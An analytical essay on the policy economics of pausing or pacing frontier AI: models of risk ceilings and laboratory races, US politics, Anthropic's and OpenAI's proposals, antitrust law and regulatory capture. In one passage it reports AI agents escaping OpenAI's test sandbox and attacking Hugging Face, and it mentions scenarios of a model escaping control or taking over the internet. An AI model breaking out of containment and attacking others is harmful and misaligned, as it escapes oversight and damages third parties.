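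Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times. If the laboratory devoted all its compute to safety, and if safety research were as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. If *a* is the actual productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed productivity, the requirement is:

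17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57

If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, for example, the work would take at least 34.4 months and the government would have to break one of its promises. Unless a government can rule out a productivity below 0.57, it cannot guarantee both promises, whatever rules it writes.

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the models. Gan also describes a schedule that would work at 0.69 or above. The laboratory would spend a year on safety research alone, then develop its models at the original pace. This would take an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its supply would have quadrupled. The rest would go to safety, and none would go to customers for the full 30 months. Gan's results do not show whether both promises are possible between 0.57 and 0.69.

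Gan calls the scenario's inputs "judgments, not estimates". Many of them, including the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The 0.57 stays the same with these lower figures only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A government that kept the original ceiling would need less safety work. The formula is therefore more useful than the 0.57, because it shows what a government would have to know before making both promises.

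Gan also assumes that the government sticks to its rule and the laboratory obeys, so the result is a separate problem from time inconsistency, although in practice one could make the other worse. In the scenario, a laboratory that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. The government would then have to accept more risk or let its rival catch up, and laboratories would try to guess which it would choose. A pause of fixed length avoids this conflict only because the government has not promised any level of safety.

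### Political will in the United States

Most of the leading laboratories are American, so a halt would depend heavily on American politicians, and President Trump does not want one. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the concerns as "a hoax". He said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying that Americans should not fear AI but that its risks needed consideration. Later that month, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits.

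In the model's terms, Trump sees a small H and a large B. He regards AI as an engine of the American stock market, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in December. If pressure from Congress or the public led him to announce a cutoff date, laboratories would have good reason to doubt he would enforce it.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The day after the election, Trump told reporters, "I have the power of the veto" (Reuters, *Democrats flex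 congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

Newsroom America reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim predicts Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027, and that Trump might sign it. But the leading proposals that the Associated Press describes are for safety standards, independent evaluations and incident reports, none of which would stop frontier training. If a halt did become law, a president who supported it could then veto a repeal, and just over a third of the votes in either chamber would sustain the veto.

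Public opinion favours limits. In an AP-NORC poll conducted in September, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the pace too fast. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

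These voters could punish a politician who abandoned a halt, which would raise R. But it's easier to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast than to support a halt once it has hurt the stock market. Public support for a complete stop also looks weaker. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits pacing better than a pause. A new group called Irreplaceable is trying to build support for a halt to all frontier AI development through a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, at a cost of at least a million dollars.

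Trump's term ends in January 2029. A later president would have to enforce any cutoff date after that, so a laboratory deciding in 2027 whether to build another data centre would have to guess who would win the election and whether the winner would keep a predecessor's promise.

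## The laboratories' case for a limit that binds them all

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, say that AI should advance more slowly than it could, but that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. They therefore want limits that apply to every laboratory. Neither wants training to stop. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," Altman wrote in September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei's September essay links to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies published in July 2026.

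### What the companies ask for

In June, Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous AI and for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he also wanted to slow development, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, as models helped to build their successors. His other reason was an accident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

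He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

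In November, Amodei outlined a law with five requirements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it judged unsafe.
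- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
- A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable new model to improve its successors.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

Without such a wait, a laboratory can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Employees would use the time to test the model and improve its security. *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that regulators could extend the period. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days, though the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put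 ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The wait is meant to slow that extra progress.

The fifth requirement, a conditional promise that the government rather than the company would enforce, comes closest to a halt. How restrictive it was would depend on the thresholds. In October, Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator would struggle to show that a model posed a threat of that size before it was trained, so such a threshold would probably be more useful for blocking releases than training.

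Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep them from China. He would let states adopt safety rules stricter than the federal ones, and he does not want compliance with the new law to protect companies from lawsuits.

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman ask less of the government. They propose two principles for shared industry standards. One would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a system that fully shared human goals might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The other would require a developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether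 people could still monitor the model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman had said in September that he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that OpenAI most clearly needed the government's help with international coordination.

Neither company appears to name a cutoff date. The 60-to-90-day wait would restart with each new model, and the thresholds would apply whenever a model reached them. A government that imposed such a wait would have to keep its word with every major model, and would give up less each time than with a dated halt, so it could build credibility through repetition, as a central bank does. But a record of enforcing 60-day waits would be weak evidence that the same government would block a training run worth billions of dollars.

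### Why a company would wait for its rivals

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It wants shared standards partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. InfoCom reports that he also says even one company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. So a company that slows down alone may fall behind without making anyone much safer.

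Gan (2026) builds a model with both of these features in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the same 18-month period as Gan's work on risk ceilings, but with three laboratories racing. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three hope to earn. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A laboratory with a one-year lead over two equal rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

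Let V be the amount by which the total risk would fall if all three laboratories took one month longer. (Gan adds up the risk month by month, so V is not quite the same as a change in the final probability.) For the three together, the only cost of the extra month is that their earnings arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent. They gain from waiting as long as:

V ≥ 0.25%

A laboratory that waits alone reduces the risk by only a third of V, because the other two keep going. It also falls behind, and its lower chance of winning the prize costs it about another 2.5 percent of its expected earnings. It gains from waiting only if:

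V / 3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, so V ≥ 8.25%

The second threshold is 33 times the first, although the laboratories fear a catastrophe equally in both cases, so they can all end up racing without any of them being reckless.

The model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
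| Three laboratories, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is much closer to a pause than to what Amodei calls pacing, since laboratories would use almost no compute to improve capability. The period ends after 69 months only because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months. By then a laboratory's supply would have grown nearly 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of it would exceed the laboratory's entire starting supply. The fourth row is a better guide to what the companies might accept, because it limits the delay to the 12 months that a rival would need to catch up. The risk in that row is still 47 percent.

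One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopted the 69-month pace and the others did not react, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61 percent, compared with 75 percent if nobody slowed down and 6 percent if everybody did. Gan finds that the others would slow down too, but not all the way to the 69-month pace. If the prize is less than three times what each laboratory would earn anyway, however, a slight slowdown by one makes the others speed up.

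A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold in the model either. At the slow pace, another month of delay would reduce the risk by only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.25 percent that a laboratory acting alone requires, so each would gain by speeding up again. The laboratories could all prefer the common rule and still break it if nobody enforced it.

### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

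The 69 months is a result of the model, but the 18 months and the 75 percent risk are inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of competition so that a race among three laboratories would take exactly 18 months. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if the other inputs were right, but it cannot show that competition is why laboratories move as fast as they do. If arriving early mattered half as much, the race would take 29.4 months and the risk would be 49 percent.

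Competition for the prize explains less of the danger when Gan assumes a risk of 25 percent at full speed. Removing the reward for speed then closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main case. These shares also depend on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the risk it creates, and only then removes the reward for speed, competition accounts for 39 percent of the gap in the main case. The average of the two orders is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

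If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no level of competition in this version of the model produces the assumed pace, because a month's delay would prevent so little harm that laboratories would go at least that fast without any prize. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is below that level, although the surveys behind it may not measure risk over the same period. Someone who accepts that estimate can still believe that laboratories race, but cannot use this version of the model to argue that the prize causes their pace.

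Gan also judges which common rule is best only by its effect on the laboratories, leaving out people who would benefit from more capable AI sooner and people outside the companies whom a catastrophe would harm. Counting the first group would favour a shorter delay, and counting the second would favour a longer one.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. As long as arriving first brings a reward and a catastrophe would hurt everyone, a laboratory has less reason to slow down alone than the group has to slow down together. The rules on Amodei's list that improve safety without limiting speed therefore leave the reward for racing in place. In the model, requiring every laboratory to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, instead of 5 percent, reduces the risk only to about 54 percent. Laboratories respond by using the other 75 percent for capability, which leaves none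 for customers. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race. Risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators would help enforce a limit, but only the waiting period and the power to block training would slow everyone down.

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every laboratory to immediately publish whatever it learns about making models more capable. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the common rule would set. Amodei instead wants stronger protection for model weights and algorithmic secrets, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He is concerned about China, and Gan acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

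No one has yet tested whether the companies would all slow down together, and it is easier for a company to agree that everyone should slow down than to accept a particular rule. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call on the day he made it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's detailed proposals have since had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

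### Antitrust law and whether a company needs permission

The laboratories could try to solve the problem by signing a contract with one another, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors that simply limit output.

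Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. A safety justification would then be unlikely to succeed. One case the firm cites is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

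An agreement's antitrust risk also depends on its wording. Companies would be safer if they agreed to fund safety research together while each set its own timetable, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint research partial protection. But such an agreement would not stop the race. Agreements that would stop it, such as a shared cap on training compute or on the use of AI to improve AI, are the most likely to look like limits on output.

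Amodei suggests in a footnote that the government could mediate between the companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Legislation would be simpler, because a company that obeys a legal limit on how fast it develops AI has not agreed to anything with its competitors. The government can also punish a rival that ignores the limit, which a waiver alone would not allow. But the companies would have to lobby for rules on their own industry, which would expose them to accusations of regulatory capture.

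David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that a company needs no permission to slow down. He is right about the law, because section 1 applies to agreements, not to a company's own decision to postpone training. Anthropic has since postponed a training run by at least six weeks. Altman conceded much of the point in September, when he wrote that laboratories need not wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin reassuring the public. Amodei also wrote that companies should set voluntary standards before Congress acts, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

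Sacks's reply answers a laboratory that uses antitrust law as an excuse for doing nothing, but not the claim that slowing down alone achieves little. That claim is about rivals' behaviour and would be true even without competition law. In Gan's model, though, one laboratory's restraint still lowers the risk from 75 percent to 61 percent or less. A company that believed those figures, and cared about more than its own earnings, might well accept a smaller chance of winning the prize for that reduction.

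The collective-action argument also does not explain why the laboratories want pacing rather than a pause. If the only problem with a pause were that others would carry on, Amodei could support one that bound everybody, including China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would. Mowshowitz suspects he would not, because Amodei also expects great benefits from AI and believes it can be built safely. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's essay does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would discover he was wrong in time to stop.

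Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Sanders on the bill to ban superintelligence, responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He too wants a limit that binds every company. But he and Amodei disagree about whether people could keep control of such a system, and an assurance that every rival would slow down would not resolve that disagreement.

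## How a laboratory could gain from a cutoff date

Casar and Amodei disagree about what people could control. Other critics question why Amodei wants limits and suspect that the limits would help his company.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). On a podcast that May, he had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that Amodei exaggerated such concerns to win headlines. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also reports that in August 2026 he called Amodei's plan for federal testing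 a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Vice President Vance has likewise suggested that AI companies asking for regulation may want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The standard statement of this suspicion is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers with Stigler, who would expect them to seek regulation that hurt somebody else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, applies his theory to technology companies and accuses them of turning "public fears into private moats", though it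 adds that not all regulation is futile or malign.

The critics' case can hold even if nobody is lying. Laboratories know when their next models will be ready, what safety measures cost and probably which rivals lack them. They also employ many of the people who could write a technical rule. An executive who sincerely fears AI will tend to propose precautions that his own company already takes, as Amodei did with embedded evaluators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says that regulatory capture in general "need not be a corrupt" process.

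The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which supports open models, suggests that Amodei's rules are really aimed at these cheaper competitors, whose weights anyone can download. It points out that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it had to use GLM, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked questions about cybersecurity. If limits removed open models from the market, a few companies would decide which questions models could answer for defenders.

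Critics disagree about whether Anthropic is protecting a lead or trying to catch up. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), raised both possibilities. A leading laboratory would want a different cutoff date from one that is behind, so a proposed date could help settle the question.

### Which date suits which laboratory

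In a hypothetical example, two laboratories have equally good models today. Laboratory A will finish its next model in month 8 and Laboratory B in month 12. The government is choosing a date when all frontier training must stop, and will let laboratories keep any model they have finished by then.

| Cutoff date | Laboratory A's next model | Laboratory B's next model | Position during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
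| Month 6 | Unfinished | Unfinished | The two remain level |
| Month 10 | Finished | Unfinished | A is alone in front |
| Month 14 | Finished | Finished | Both have new models |

Laboratory A would do best with a date between months 8 and 12, because B could not catch up while the halt lasted. B would prefer a date in month 6 over one in month 10, and might campaign for an immediate halt simply because it was behind. A date in month 14 would stop neither model, so both laboratories could win credit for accepting it without giving up anything until the next generation of models.

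The date that a laboratory asks for is therefore evidence of its motive. Suppose outsiders think A is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. They also think the two types would choose dates with these invented probabilities:

| Date A asks for | If A is sincere | If A is strategic | Chance that A is strategic, given its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Month 10 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
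| Month 14 | 10% | 25% | 71% |

A request for a cutoff in month 6 is persuasive evidence that A is sincere, because A would have to give up its own new model. A request for month 10 is less conclusive, since a sincere laboratory might also choose that date if it thought inspectors needed ten months to prepare. A could remove much of the doubt by offering to shelve its month-8 model as well.

Outsiders rarely know the laboratories' schedules. Anthropic itself supplied its November and January dates, for example. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a cutoff date, so the test applies only loosely to what they do propose.

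Amodei's waiting period would be a poor way to freeze the ranking. If A and B each had to wait three months before using a new model for research, A could start in month 11 and B in month 15. A would still be four months ahead, but it would have less chance to turn a small lead into a large one. His proposal to block models whose safeguards have fallen behind their capabilities looks more useful to Anthropic, since it would favour whichever company had the best safeguards.

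### Finishing before the ban

A laboratory can also change its own schedule to suit the date. In a second invented example, a government announces that large training runs must stop in month 12. A laboratory had planned to start a four-month run in month 14. It can still finish in time if it starts in month 8, but it will have fewer chips. If its compute doubles every six months, starting *d* months early leaves it with this share of the compute it had planned to use:

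2^(−*d*/6), which for *d* = 6 is one half

The laboratory would also lose six months of improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues rely on a threefold annual gain, which is a factor of about 1.7 over six months, so the early run would be equivalent to about 29 percent of the planned one. That is a large loss, but if the laboratory obeyed the ban without rushing a run first, it would have no new model.

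The ban has mixed effects on the public. It leads the laboratory to finish a smaller model in month 12, after six months less safety research, instead of a larger one in month 18. Between those months, the world has a more capable model than it would have had if the government had done nothing. The ban begins to help in month 18, when the larger model would otherwise have been finished. If the government abandoned the ban in month 15 and the laboratory then trained the larger model, the announcement would have led to the smaller model's early release and delayed the larger one by only a month.

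Grandfathering makes it more profitable to rush a model to completion before the cutoff. If the rule exempts every model finished by month 12, the laboratory can sell its early model throughout the ban, and no competitor can train a better one. If the model earns $1 billion a month and the ban lasts two years, the exemption is worth $24 billion. Without it, the laboratory would have to withdraw the model as soon as training ended, and would have little reason to rush.

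Governments have good reasons to exempt models trained before the cutoff, because customers come to rely on them and a ban that removed them would meet more resistance. A government could instead exempt only models whose training began before the announcement. Laboratories would then gain nothing by rushing to train models before the cutoff, but the halt on new models would in effect begin on the day of the announcement. A government that wanted to allow more time could cap the size of training runs between the announcement and the cutoff.

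The Sanders bill appears to exempt only released models, so a laboratory that wanted an exemption for a finished model would have to release it before the law took effect. That would encourage laboratories to cut short their safety tests.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can benefit a company even if it stops nobody and costs the company money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if prices rise by more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to A's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices by $2, A can do the same and earn $1 more per customer, as long as it does not lose many of them. Unlike in a price war, A does not have to lose money first, and the strategy can work even if the rivals stay in business.

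Safety rules can have this effect because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. If evaluators and reports cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, they would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. They would take about 0.14 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion in the year to September according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might license frontier models, finds that approval systems can favour large, established producers even without lobbying, because companies with many products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, fears that under Amodei's plan the incumbents would write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

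Anthropic replies that its rules would not apply to small companies. The framework it published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A critic quoted by the conservative site Hot Air objects that current frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. But this ignores the financial test, which would exempt a start-up that trained a fairly large model. Exempting small companies is not unusual. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bind only companies with more than $500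 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The exemption largely resolves the complaint about small start-ups. It helps a well-funded newcomer less, because such a company might spend $1 billion on research long before it earned much. This is also the kind of company most likely to threaten Anthropic.

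An exemption for small companies would do almost nothing under a cutoff date. If a rule requires tests, small companies can grow while exempt and start paying for the tests once they can afford to. A halt that forbids training above a set limit would keep every company below the limit from passing it. Companies already above it would keep their models and face no new competitors at the frontier until the halt ended. A cutoff date would therefore protect incumbents more than anything Amodei has proposed, whatever its supporters' motives.

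Open models pose a similar problem. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argues that no law can let anyone publish any model they like and also address catastrophic risks. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator with no interest in protecting Anthropic might therefore restrict the most capable open models, and the restriction would still help companies that sell access to closed models.

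### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support politicians who did.

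The American Conservative uses the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to criticize Amodei and his allies. But the Sunday closing laws in Yandle's story could have been good policy even though bootleggers profited from them. If bootleggers replaced only some of the lost sales, people drank less on Sundays, as the Baptists wanted, and that may have been worth the inconvenience.

The same reasoning applies to the first timing example. A cutoff in month 10 would serve A's interests and would also prevent B's model. If both new models were dangerous, a cutoff in month 6 would be better because it would prevent both, but the month 10 cutoff would still be better than none, unless A used its model more dangerously because it had no competitor.

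Self-interest can do more damage to the details of a rule. One of Yandle's examples is the 1977 amendments to the American Clean Air Act, which effectively made new coal-fired power stations install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This pleased mining companies that sold high-sulphur coal, because power stations had less reason to switch to cleaner coal. The law reduced pollution, but at a higher cost than necessary. In a training halt, the corresponding details would be the date, the compute limit and the exemption for existing models.

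The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to guard against this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask that any policy avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. These aims may conflict, because a rule that rewarded caution would help the companies with the most money to spend on it.

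### A mild limit to prevent a strict one

A laboratory that expects regulation may prefer to propose a mild version before somebody else proposes a strict one. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A distant cutoff date could help prevent such regulation. A promise to stop in 2030, for instance, would have little effect on a laboratory for years and might persuade some legislators that they did not need the Sanders bill.

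Anthropic's confidential draft bill is evidence that it has tried something similar. The bill would have let the government block only models that threatened great harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though in June Anthropic had said that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

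The high threshold in Anthropic's bill, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, had already appeared in the House draft of June. But the House draft used it to define the risks that companies had to plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's bill used it to decide when the government could intervene, which is much more restrictive.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left the states unconstrained. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty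 reasonable" and said that other frontier laboratories had done less, although he thought a rival House bill was stronger.

In a November essay, six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for broader blocking powers and opposed most limits on state laws. Tech Trenches treats the private draft as a better guide than the public essay to what Anthropic wants. That suspicion is reasonable, but a private draft may also show only what a company thinks can pass. The bill Anthropic supports when Congress returns to the subject should be better evidence than either document.

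### Permission to slow down together

Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the antitrust waiver Amodei wants would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The American Conservative sees this as a request to form a cartel. Laboratories spend heavily on training because their rivals do, so if they all agreed to slow down, each could save money without falling behind.

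The magazine compares the proposal to American railways, which once wanted the law to make them publish their rates. Published rates exposed any company that secretly undercut the others, and so helped to keep prices high. Verification would work in much the same way for AI, because evaluators who could tell whether a laboratory was breaking a safety agreement could also tell whether it was breaking a commercial one. This is a good reason for a government to keep any waiver narrow and to let regulators see what the companies discuss, though it does not make evaluators a bad idea.

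The idea that Anthropic wants to save money is less convincing. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. It would have to keep paying during a pause, but it could use the computing power to serve more customers, so a pause might still raise its profits if it had more demand than it could meet. The magazine's theory fits OpenAI better, because the magazine reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue.

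### Investors, staff and customers

A laboratory might also benefit from the announcement itself, whether or not a limit followed. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Three days later it published the report in which it said the world should have the option to pause frontier development. The Fudan researchers note that safety is what most distinguishes Anthropic's brand, and that a warning about how powerful its models have become also advertises them. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

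Anthropic expects some commercial benefit. It wrote in its prospectus that "the market will reward" safe and reliable AI, but it also described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The benefit for recruitment is clearer. Amodei says many employees joined because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz notes that candidates may mention such practices because they know what Anthropic wants to hear.

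Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic issued each of its 2026 warnings close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic told investors that it releases models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence", so almost anything it published would be close to a launch. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning it announced the training delay, but index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus as something that might reduce its revenue.

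### Elon Musk and the 2023 letter

A laboratory that is behind can benefit from persuading the leader to stop first. Critics suspect Elon Musk of trying this in 2023. He registered a company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March. Newspapers discovered the new company in April. Musk announced xAI on 12 July and released its first model, Grok, to a limited group of users in November.

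The six-month minimum pause that the letter proposed would have ended in September, before Grok appeared. The proposal covered only training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and the first Grok scored below GPT-4 on xAI's published tests. The pause would therefore have held back OpenAI while leaving Musk free to hire researchers, buy chips and train his first model. Musk was in B's position in the timing example when he asked for the early date.

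On a more sympathetic reading, Musk may have signed the letter out of fear of AI, expecting it to fail, and started xAI in case it did. In 2014 he had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because of that fear. When he presented xAI, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think it realistic.

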